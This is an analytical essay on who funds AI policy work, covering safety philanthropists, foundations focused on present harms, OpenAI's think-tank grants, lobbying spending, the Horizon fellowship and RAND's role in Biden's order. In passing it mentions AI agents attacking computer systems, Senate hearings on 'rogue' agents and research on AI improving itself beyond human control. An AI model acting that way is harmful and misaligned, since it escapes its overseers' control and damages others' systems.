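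The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, got most of its wealth from one gift. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens that unexpectedly yielded about $500 million, according to Particle.news' *Vitalik Buterin Breaks With Future of Life Institute Over AI Lobbying*. Buterin says the institute planned to focus on research but then turned to political advocacy. He no longer considers himself closely aligned with it, and warns that well-funded lobbying could lead to authoritarian results or a ban on open-source AI. The institute kept campaigning. A donor who gives all the money at once has little power to steer the recipient afterwards, which is one reason foundations prefer grants that come up for renewal.

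Several of these donors also have a financial stake in AI, and four of the main funders of AI safety have ties to early investors in Anthropic. The company's announcement of its first large funding round, in May 2021, names Tallinn as the lead investor. It also names the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. That centre is now Macroscopic, which, according to the bulletin's forecast, will give $100 million in 2026.

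Critics suspect that such donors want rules that Anthropic can afford and its smaller rivals can't. That worry is reasonable for licences or costly audits, but it makes less sense for Tallinn's speed limits and off-switches, which would probably reduce the value of his own shares. Donors' AI shares could also influence their grantees, who can expect more money if the companies prosper.

Donations from Anthropic's staff may strengthen this link. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a "potential wave" of new philanthropic money. It doesn't name the source, but Anthropic's staff are an obvious possibility. Coefficient Giving now depends mainly on one couple,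 though it reports that other donors supplied more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025.

### Foundations concerned with present harms

The main rival source of philanthropic money is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that includes MacArthur, Ford, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network. It promised $500 million over five years so that people would "have a stake in the future" of AI, in the words of MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy described the aim more bluntly in its headline, *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence*. That averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026, and the money also has to cover the arts, education, labour and democracy.

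The coalition announced its first $18 million in May 2026. Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* (2026) lists nine groups that got $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology and, for journalism, the Pulitzer Center. Another $3 million went to a civic education programme, and the coalition set aside $10 million for an open call. Granted AI's *Humanity AI's First $18M* counts twelve groups, but that would bring the total to $19 million, so nine is more likely to be right. Granted AI also found no sign that groups had competed for these first grants.

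Foundations like Ford and MacArthur get their money from broad investment portfolios, which probably include technology shares. Mozilla's stake is easier to see, because the Mozilla Foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox browser, and most of that company's revenue comes from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine. Mozilla's support for critics of large technology companies therefore runs against its financial interest.

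The AI Now Institute refuses corporate donations and says that its funders neither earmark money for specific projects nor influence its findings. If so, it has a good defence against the charge that funders steer its work. But they may still have chosen it for its views, since foundations that worry about corporate power have good reason to fund an institute that shares their worry. Coefficient Giving likewise has good reason to choose grantees that share its concerns.

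### OpenAI's grants to think tanks

In April 2026 OpenAI published a set of policy proposals, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, and invited outside groups to apply for money to test or challenge them. More than 400 people and organisations applied. In August OpenAI chose 14 projects, which will share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. The projects will run for six months and report in 2027.

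OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes each one, and nine of them concern the economy:

- The conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI) and the liberal Urban Institute will plan for low, moderate and high levels of job disruption.
- The Progressive Policy Institute will design benefits that don't depend on having one employer, including "livelihood insurance" that pays out when an entire occupation changes.
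- The Tax Foundation will study what happens to public revenue if AI shifts income from wages to profits.
- The Abundance Institute will compare how US states can supply electricity to data centres.
- The Windfall Trust will run working groups on AI and economic policy in several countries.
- In Brussels, the Centre for European Policy Studies will examine who benefits from AI-driven productivity, and the European Centre for International Political Economy will compare ways for citizens to own a share of the economy.
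- In Brazil, a mathematics institute will study what researchers need in order to use AI well, and a São Paulo hospital will test a system for organising patients' records.

The other five are about "resilience". The Institute for Security and Technology will define warning signs that an AI system is improving itself beyond human control. The Nuclear Threat Initiative will work on how countries could share information about biological risks from AI, and the Council on Strategic Risks will train national-security staff in AI safety. Universities in Singapore and South Korea will use AI to simulate how households respond to government payments and to assess how well a parliament does its job.

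The grants are small, averaging $71,000 in cash, about 40 percent of the $180,000 estimated earlier for a substantial think-tank report. Recipients will have to find the rest, so OpenAI's money probably affects which project they do first more than whether they can do research at all. The credits also cost OpenAI less than their face value. The grants were a cheap way to set an agenda, since for $1 million OpenAI persuaded more than 400 applicants to spend time on questions it had posed.

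OpenAI says decisions about AI "should not be made by technology companies alone". In *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026), its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, makes a similar argument and calls think tanks "laboratories of democracy". The range of recipients supports this, and a good definition of runaway self-improvement could lead to rules that OpenAI would find expensive. But most of the projects take the rapid spread of AI for granted and ask how governments should adapt. None of the project summaries mentions developers' legal liability or mandatory audits. Without seeing the rejected applications, we can't tell whether OpenAI turned down proposals on those topics.

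OpenAI sells products that AI rules would cover. In 2025 it and Google backed a proposal in Congress to block state AI rules, arguing that a patchwork of laws would stifle innovation, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Anthropic opposed the proposal.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has far more money. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion* (Beaty, 2026) reports that the foundation promised to give away $1 billion within a year, for health research and for softening AI's effects on jobs and mental health. The bulletin estimates that $250 million will go to AI safety in 2026. The foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth $130 billion in October 2025, so a rule that cut the company's value by 1 percent would cost the foundation $1.3 billion, more than the whole pledge. A grantee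 that recommended such a rule would be asking its funder to accept that loss.

Other AI companies have paid for similar work. Google announced a $20 million fund in 2023 for think tanks and universities, including Brookings, CNAS, the R Street Institute and the Institute for Security and Technology. The fund's stated aim was to encourage responsible AI. Anthropic started a programme in 2025 that offers researchers grants to study AI's economic effects. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund in 2024 to counter deceptive AI content. Meta, then called Facebook, gave $7.5 million to an AI ethics institute in Munich in 2019.

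### Donors to market-oriented institutes

Funding for the light-regulation argument is harder to trace because many of the institutes that make it don't have to name their donors. Charles Koch, whose company makes fuel, chemicals and electronic components, helped found the Cato Institute in the 1970s and has backed free-market institutes ever since. He says he funds them because he believes in limited government, a belief he held long before AI became a political issue.

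Public grants don't divide neatly into two camps. AEI has received money from OpenAI, and in 2026 it also received a four-year, $1 million grant from MacArthur, a member of Humanity AI, though MacArthur Foundation's *American Enterprise Institute for Public Policy Research* doesn't link the grant to AI. Tallinn's fund gave $189,000 in 2023 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a market-oriented technology group, according to Longterm Wiki. Donors may fund such groups because they want conservative allies or value a particular researcher. Either way, one name on a donor list isn't a safe guide to a think tank's position on AI.

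### Britain, Europe and China

Governments also pay for AI research, and they can steer it openly. Britain put an initial £100 million into what became its AI Safety Institute in 2023. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change favoured work on catastrophic risk and crime over some of the present harms that other groups want studied. Few private funders have left such clear evidence of steering research. Ministers said the change would protect citizens and support growth, but the government also has a stake because it wants AI companies to invest in Britain.

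The Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former British prime minister, is the clearest British example of a think tank funded by a large private donor. The investigative news organisations Lighthouse Reports and Democracy for Sale reported in 2025 that Larry Ellison had given or pledged at least £257 million to the institute since 2021. Ellison co-founded Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing to governments and builds data centres for AI. In February 2025 he told Blair at a public event that governments should combine all their data so that AI could use it. The institute published a plan for a national data library that month.

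The Labour Party had already promised a national data library in its 2024 manifesto, which makes the timing less suspicious than it looks. Blair and Ellison also agreed about related ideas long before the money arrived. Ellison offered the US government free software for a national identity database in 2001, and Blair's government passed a law to introduce identity cards in 2006. This suggests that Ellison chose to fund someone who already agreed with him. Even so, with £257 million, a view that both men sincerely held can reach officials in many countries repeatedly.

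Brussels has a much smaller philanthropic sector. The European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from foundations, gave out €2.4 million in 2025. It wants public-interest groups to have a say on how AI affects areas such as healthcare, migration and consumer rights. Its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) reports a record 325 proposals for its AI accountability grants. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, estimated in 2025 that the digital industry spends €151 million a year lobbying the European Union. That figure covers every digital issue, so it overstates the imbalance on AI, but the industry probably still spends more on it.

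In China the state is the main funder. In 2015 the Communist Party and the government called for 50 to 100 "high-end" think tanks by 2020, all under Party leadership. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences reports directly to the cabinet, and the institute that does much of the technical work on AI standards reports to the industry ministry. Since 2017 foreign foundations have needed an official Chinese sponsor and police registration to open an office in China. Chinese experts still disagree in public about how dangerous AI is. But a study of whether state money changes what they say would face the problem Egeland and Pelopidas had with nuclear think tanks, because almost every influential institute depends on the state.

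### The main grants compared

The table lists examples from each group of funders. The sums shouldn't be added together, because they cover different periods and some are pledges.

| Funder | Recipient | Sum | Year | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Resolution | $160 million | 2026 | Technical safety research | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | 2026 | Data on AI progress | Coefficient Giving |
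| Jaan Tallinn | Many groups | $34.9 million | 2025 | Mostly reducing extinction risk | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Vitalik Buterin | Future of Life Institute | About $500 million | 2021 | Research, by Buterin's account | Particle.news |
| Humanity AI | Nine groups | $500,000 each | 2026 | AI in the public interest | Causeartist |
| MacArthur Foundation | AEI | $1 million over four years | 2026 | None stated | MacArthur Foundation |
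| OpenAI | 14 projects | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits | 2026 | Economic opportunity and resilience | OpenAI |
| OpenAI Foundation | Various | $1 billion (pledge) | 2026 | Health, jobs and mental health | Beaty |
| Google | Think tanks and universities | $20 million | 2023 | Responsible AI | Google |
| Larry Ellison | Tony Blair Institute | At least £257 million, including pledges | 2021–2025 | Wider work of the institute | Lighthouse Reports |
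| European AI & Society Fund | Groups across Europe | €2.4 million | 2025 | AI in the public interest | European AI & Society Fund |

Adding up donors' totals would also count some money twice because, according to the bulletin, a grant from Coefficient Giving to another grant-maker can appear in both rows of its table. Supposed opponents sometimes contribute to the same fund. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety research, and its other backers included Tallinn, Schmidt and the Packard Foundation, which later joined Humanity AI.

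### What companies spend on lobbying

Organisations that lobby the US government must report their spending every quarter. Official filings for 2025 total $5.33 billion across all subjects, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, while a newsletter in the Archive of Political Emails puts the total at $5.08 billion. Eight large technology companies spent $71 million, or a little over 1 percent, according to *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories During First Year* by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Its list leaves out Amazon and Anthropic.

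The table compares an average quarter in 2025 with the second quarter of 2026. The 2026 figures come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), and the 2025 figure for Anthropic comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

| Company | Total for 2025 | Average quarter, 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
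| Meta | $26.3 million | $6.6 million | $6.0 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.6 million | $4.2 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | $2.5 million | $3.0 million |
| Nvidia | $5.0 million | $1.2 million | $1.3 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $0.8 million | $2.0 million |
| OpenAI | $3.0 million | $0.7 million | $1.2 million |

Meta still spends the most on lobbying, at $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). But spending by Anthropic and OpenAI is growing much faster. Together with Nvidia, they spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23 percent more than in the second (POGO, 2026, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*).

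That implies a second-quarter total of $6.1 million, but the table's figures for the same three companies add up to only $4.5 million. POGO, a government watchdog, may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms reported to the companies' own totals, which should already include those fees. LegiList avoids this double counting by using only the larger of the two figures. Google's spending is also uncertain. Axios gives $3.6 million for the second quarter and Issue One gives $5.3 million for Google's parent company, perhaps because they count different subsidiaries.

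Companies report a single lobbying total covering all issues, so these sums include spending on issues other than AI policy. Meta, for example, also lobbied on child safety and privacy. Anthropic spent a record amount in a quarter when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it and its models went offline, so some of the increase probably went toward dealing with that emergency rather than supporting safety rules.

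Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that clients paid outside firms almost $130 million for AI-related lobbying in 2025. The figure is too high in one respect, because it counts the whole fee when a filing mentions AI among other subjects. It is too low in others, because it leaves out companies' own lobbyists and can't include consultants who advise on strategy without registering as lobbyists. One defence company used a large lobbying firm in this way, so the fees never appeared in the records.

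Counting lobbyists has similar problems. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the hirings. Most of these lobbyists also worked on other subjects, and someone who mentioned AI once counts as much as someone who worked on it all year. The study found more than 1,000 clients, while an OpenSecrets analysis in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* found 774. The totals may differ partly because Public Citizen included data centres and self-driving vehicles.

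Corporate clients don't all want the same thing. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025 to defend copyright against AI companies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic, itself an AI company, has given $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour safety rules. So Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, was wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

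It would be just as misleading to compare Coefficient Giving's $1 billion with OpenAI's $3 million and conclude that the safety side is hundreds of times richer. A grant for technical research pays for scientists and computers. Lobbying money pays for the kind of help to congressional offices that Hall and Deardorff described. It also pays for information about which members are friendly, as *Capitol Hill Climbing* (cainhillier, 2026) explains. Charities can do only a limited amount of lobbying. A fair comparison would need each side's spending on AI policy alone, which neither the foundations' grant totals nor the companies' lobbying reports provide.

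## Did philanthropic money put catastrophic AI risk on Washington's agenda?

Nobody has good totals for what each side spends on AI policy, but Open Philanthropy's work in Washington is fairly well documented. The funder, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, helped start a think tank at Georgetown University, gave money to RAND, and created a fellowship that places AI experts in government offices. Members of Congress now talk openly about AI disasters. Critics attribute this to the grants, but AI itself also changed enormously over the same years.

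### From Georgetown to the executive order

Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risk in 2015 and made its first large investment in Washington in 2019, when it gave $55 million to launch CSET. The centre's founder, Jason Matheny, had run a research agency for the US intelligence services. Much of CSET's early work was about computer chips, Chinese technology policy and the supply of AI engineers, which officials already cared about. Most of that work didn't mention the catastrophic-risk argument, so CSET is better evidence that the money paid for expertise and contacts than that it spread the argument directly.

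Matheny went on to work in the Biden White House and took over RAND in 2022. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risk, according to a letter to Matheny from Senator Ted Cruz, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Of this, $10.5 million came in October, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describes it as a gift for Matheny to spend at his discretion. He had the same discretion over a later gift of $2.5 million, which he put towards policy training and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation emerging technology fellowships and research* explains that Matheny's earlier work had impressed the funder. Luke Muehlhauser, who had once interviewed Frickel about how intellectual movements succeed, recommended the $2.5 million gift.

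A gift with so few conditions gives the funder little formal control over the research. Open Philanthropy was backing someone whose judgement it already trusted, which is a selection effect, though Matheny also had reason to hope for more funding.

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Its fourth section required companies training the most powerful models to notify the government and share the results of safety tests. Cruz's letter recounts a Politico report from that December, which said that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked on the fourth section in particular. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Another reply, in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), was that RAND exists to research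 important topics and share its findings.

Cruz also pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee. This is weaker evidence of RAND's influence than it sounds, because the official testified on 19 September, about six weeks before Biden signed the order, when the White House presumably already had a draft. The official may have been repeating advice RAND had already given, or backing measures the administration had already chosen.

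The timing of the grants weakens the case a little further. About two-thirds of the $16 million came in the month of the signing, too late to pay for much of the drafting unless RAND had started work after being promised the money. The remaining $5.5 million could have helped pay for it. RAND also gets most of its funding from government contracts, so it might have advised the White House without the grants. Even so, the order is the strongest evidence that Open Philanthropy's grantees influenced policy, because RAND's drafts apparently helped shape legal requirements. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

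### A year in a government office

The fellowship also predates the public excitement about AI. Applications for Open Philanthropy's first class of fellows were due on 15 September 2021, fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy sought people with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology, and asked them for a statement of motivation. It offered fellows training, introductions to hiring managers and a salary. A fellow in Congress might draft legislation or prepare for hearings.

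Open Philanthropy put $2.9 million into the 2022 group, in which it lists 15 fellows: ten at think tanks and other nonprofits, three in federal agencies and two in the Senate. That is about $191,000 per fellow, close to the earlier estimate of $179,000 for a year in a legislator's office, though the total included some grants to host organisations.

In 2022 the fellowship still belonged to Open Philanthropy, although news stories often describe this $2.9 million as seed money for the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which grew out of the programme. Remco Zwetsloot, who had helped launch CSET, ran the fellowship and then turned it into a separate nonprofit. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot described the funder as "really hands-off" and said that Horizon takes no policy positions. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike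 Levine, told Politico that the funder "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement", as the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

The original call doesn't fit easily with these replies. Open Philanthropy issued it in its own name, and a placement could be renewed only if Open Philanthropy, the fellow and the host all agreed. The two accounts could both be true if Open Philanthropy left the daily decisions to Zwetsloot's team, whom Levine described as its consultants. But Open Philanthropy had decided which subjects the fellows should know about and what kind of person should apply.

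Some of the donors behind Horizon's later funding are not public. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Tax records collected by Grantable show another $10.9 million in 2024 from two charities, National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, accounts whose owners recommend gifts, and the records name the charity rather than the owner. Horizon told the Examiner that its donors "span the ideological spectrum", which may be true but can't be checked against the tax records.

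Horizon refuses government and corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, and Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that it turns away donors who want to influence specific policies. The rule is sensible, but it wouldn't exclude a donor who expected that having more AI experts in government would by itself lead to stricter regulation.

There is demand for such experts. In *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, Irwin (2026) found that no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to become the first. A fellow's influence can also outlast the grant. Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors, reports that everyone who had completed the fellowship went on to work in policy or public service.

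### What the two investigations found

Politico published its investigation of the fellowship in October 2023, while the Senate was deciding how to approach AI legislation. Majority leader Chuck Schumer was relying on help from Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that each of the three had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two congressional committees that handle AI.

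Those placements are well documented. Politico inferred from them that the fellows belonged to a network "pushing Washington to focus on the technology's long-term risks". Lazzaro went further and called the influence covert, which is unfair, since Open Philanthropy had published the names and hosts of its first fellows and Horizon advertised its own. A fellow in an office does give a funder's favoured subject more staff time. To show that a fellow changed policy, a reporter would need to find a hearing or a bill clause that would have been different without the fellow.

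The Washington Examiner tried to make that connection in November 2025. According to Horizon's profiles, one fellow supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another researched them at the agency that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks also hosted a fellow, and during that time his office worked with Elizabeth Warren's on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American customers before foreign ones.

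The Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped with the bill but got no response. Horizon replied that host organisations entirely determine what fellows work on. An unnamed source close to Horizon said some fellows were sceptical of export controls and others had published essays against heavy regulation and apocalyptic predictions. The Examiner counted nine fellows whom Horizon had placed with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats.

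A fellow may well have helped Banks write the bill. But Banks was a China hawk long before that, so this looks like the kind of help Hall and Deardorff described, given to a legislator who was already sympathetic. The bill also failed that year, because Congress left it out of the final defence act. The money came largely from a philanthropist with investments in AI, and Nvidia, the company with most to lose, opposed the bill. Tim Stretton of the watchdog POGO therefore wasn't quite right when he told the Examiner that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress".

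Horizon's recruitment is a better reason for suspicion. Horizon told the Examiner that it doesn't screen for ideology, yet *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a notice on an effective altruism website, lists the programme under "global catastrophic risks". Horizon presumably advertises elsewhere too, but if many applicants come through such sites, the programme could lean towards one view even if it rejected nobody for their views.

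### Did the grants come first?

Some critics think the catastrophic-risk argument gained influence because rich people paid to promote it, rather than because it was persuasive. The table lists Open Philanthropy's main grants in Washington alongside other things that could have worried officials.

| Year | Open Philanthropy's grants | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $55 million to launch CSET | OpenAI delays the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse |
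| 2022 | $2.9 million for the first 15 fellows | OpenAI releases ChatGPT in November |
| 2023 | $16 million to RAND; launch grants to Horizon | OpenAI releases GPT-4; leading scientists warn of extinction; Biden signs his order |
| 2024 | $2.5 million more to RAND | California's governor vetoes an AI safety bill, SB 1047 |
| 2026 | More than $1 billion expected, mostly outside Washington | AI agents attack computer systems; Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |

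Funding alone does not explain well why Congress took up catastrophic AI risk in 2023 rather than earlier. CSET had been briefing officials for almost four years when ChatGPT appeared, yet extinction had barely come up in hearings. Interest then jumped within months, much faster than the grants grew.

ChatGPT made officials interested in AI, but it doesn't fully explain their attention to catastrophic risk, because they could have focused entirely on cheating in schools or lost jobs. Warnings from scientists help to explain it. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Later that month he, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the main AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

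These warnings were not entirely independent of the money, because donors funded the groups that collected the signatures. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, had a grant from Open Philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the March open letter calling for a six-month pause, had a large donation from Buterin. Donors probably didn't buy Hinton's opinion, though, since he had given up a senior job at Google to express it.

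The September 2026 case is even harder to attribute to funding. Coxon, a researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic, resigned, gave up his shares and wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, according to *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026).

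By the end of the week, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). In a letter the following week, members of both parties urged House leaders to act before "true catastrophes occur" (FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, 2026). Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley also pressed for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

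No grant paid for Coxon's post, but Hubinger had earlier worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Open Philanthropy funded, and Senator Blumenthal had a Horizon fellow in 2023. Years of grants may have helped produce people who could give the warning and staff who knew how to respond to it. Philanthropists also support journalism about AI, for example through the Tarbell fellowships.

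The News International's article argues that Congress had ignored earlier warnings from Hinton and others, and that Hubinger's quick confirmation made the difference this time. That exaggerates, because the 2023 warnings preceded Biden's order and a series of Senate forums. AI had also become much more capable since then. When Hawley chaired a hearing on "rogue" AI agents at the end of September (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026), he was responding to a problem that most senators would have considered science fiction three years earlier.

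This suggests that the money affected how officials responded once they were worried more than it affected whether they worried. ChatGPT opened what Kingdon would call a policy window, and Open Philanthropy had spent years funding people who had proposals ready. Without those people, Biden might still have issued an order on AI, but its section on the most powerful models might have been weaker.

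A better test would compare offices that got a Horizon fellow with offices that wanted one and missed out. This would be possible if Horizon has far more interested offices than fellows, as do two similar programmes cited in Open Philanthropy's call for fellows. One of those had 100 offices interested in 30 people. If the offices that got a Horizon fellow went on to hold more hearings on catastrophic risk, the fellows would be a likely cause. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, since fellows help choose where they go and may prefer offices that already share their interests.

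### Would the rules favour the leading companies?

Critics also charge that safety rules would protect the companies that donors have invested in. Suppose audits and reports cost every AI developer $10 million a year. A company with revenue of $10 billion would pay 0.1 percent of it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would pay half. The big company would gain overall if losing some competitors raised its profits by more than $10 million. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, after a 1983 paper by Steven Salop and David Scheffman.

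In his letter, Cruz made this charge against Biden's order, which he said would "protect powerful and established AI companies". He wrote that Matheny belonged to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body that helps choose the company's directors. Matheny had left the trust nine months before the letter, but he was a member while the White House was preparing the order, which was a real conflict of interest. Cruz had less basis for calling Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit, and its main donor had invested in Anthropic, but neither company controlled it.

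Anthropic has faced the charge more than any other company. In October 2025 the White House adviser David Sacks accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic's support for safety rules is compatible with self-interest, because it has the staff to comply with them and customers who value its reputation for caution.

Levine replied to Politico that rules for the most advanced models would apply only to companies with vast resources, and would therefore help start-ups. Biden's order worked roughly this way. Its reporting rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a scale that no publicly known model had reached. In the example above, the large company would still pay $10 million and the start-up would pay nothing.

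Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the Biden White House, disagreed, arguing that limits on who could work on "risky" AI would favour today's leaders. This is more convincing for licences than for reports, since a regulator can refuse a licence to a newcomer. Thresholds also become outdated. If training a model at the threshold costs $100 million and the price of computing falls by 30 percent a year, the same model will cost about $17 million five years later. A rule meant for the largest companies would then cover much smaller ones unless somebody updated it.

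Most of the leading AI companies opposed state AI rules, which is also evidence against the idea that such rules favour them. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic asked for changes and then gave the bill cautious support. In 2025 OpenAI and Google also backed the attempt to block state AI rules.

That reply has become weaker. By September 2026 OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). House Democrat Greg Landsman told Solender that everyone in the industry wanted regulation. But companies can support a national law because it might replace stricter state laws or because they expect to influence its details, so their support doesn't show that they want to shut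 out competitors.

The charge is easier to judge one bill at a time. Representative Ted Lieu's bill, as Solender describes it, would require a "kill switch" in any AI system, which could be expensive for a small developer. Hawley wants to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Liability would probably burden large companies more, since they have more to lose in court, while a start-up that couldn't pay damages would simply go bankrupt. Knowing that philanthropists support safety rules in general therefore isn't enough to tell which companies would benefit.

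### Did extinction crowd out other harms?

Critics told Politico that talk of long-term risks would divert Congress from rules against harms that AI was already causing. Their worry has a respectable basis in sociology. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued that the attention a problem receives doesn't depend only on how serious it is. Problems compete for space in "public arenas" such as legislatures, courts, newspapers, research and private foundations. Each arena has a carrying capacity. A newspaper has limited pages, for example, and a committee has limited days for hearings.

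Hilgartner and Bosk thought that drama and novelty help a problem win public attention, while repetition makes it stale. Extinction is clearly more dramatic and novel than a biased hiring program. Attention also spreads from one arena to another, because journalists report on hearings and legislators read the news. People compete over which problems get attention and also over how each problem is defined. "AI risk" can mean a machine that escapes human control or a landlord's software that rejects tenants unfairly, and whoever establishes the usual meaning has an advantage in every arena.

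Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this worry in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, each participant saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of present harms or as a benefit, and then said how much various risks worried them. The headlines were assigned at random, so they probably caused any differences between the groups' answers.

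Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Every group was much more concerned about the present harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence that hearing about extinction doesn't distract the public from other problems.

But a survey participant can give two risks the highest possible score, while a committee with one free morning has to choose between them. The experiments also showed participants only a few headlines, which is brief exposure compared with years of briefings. They did not measure how legislators spend their time or which grants a foundation turns down, where crowding out would do the most damage.

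The limited evidence from Washington doesn't show much crowding out. Biden's order had separate sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. Of the nine AI forums that Schumer held for senators in 2023, one was about catastrophic risk, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. Even the fellowship supported some work on present harms. One of Open Philanthropy's first fellows went to the Center for Democracy and Technology, which later received a grant from Humanity AI, and Zwetsloot mentioned another who worked on auditing AI tools for equity. Critics could answer that even one forum was too many, or that laws on discrimination would have passed if senators had concentrated on them. But Congress passes few AI bills of any kind. The News International counts more than 150 in one recent Congress, none of which became law.

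Congressional offices probably lack staff time more than they lack concern. One senior House Democrat told Solender that it would be "a waste" for staff to learn about AI in depth if a special committee could do it for them. Other Democrats have proposed such a committee, which would enlarge the arena that Hilgartner and Bosk describe. The fellowship also enlarges it by adding staff whom Congress doesn't pay for, so an office could work on catastrophic risk without doing less on discrimination. Floor time is harder to expand. When Coxon resigned, the House had only a few working days left before the election, and its leaders planned to use some of them for a bill on data centres.

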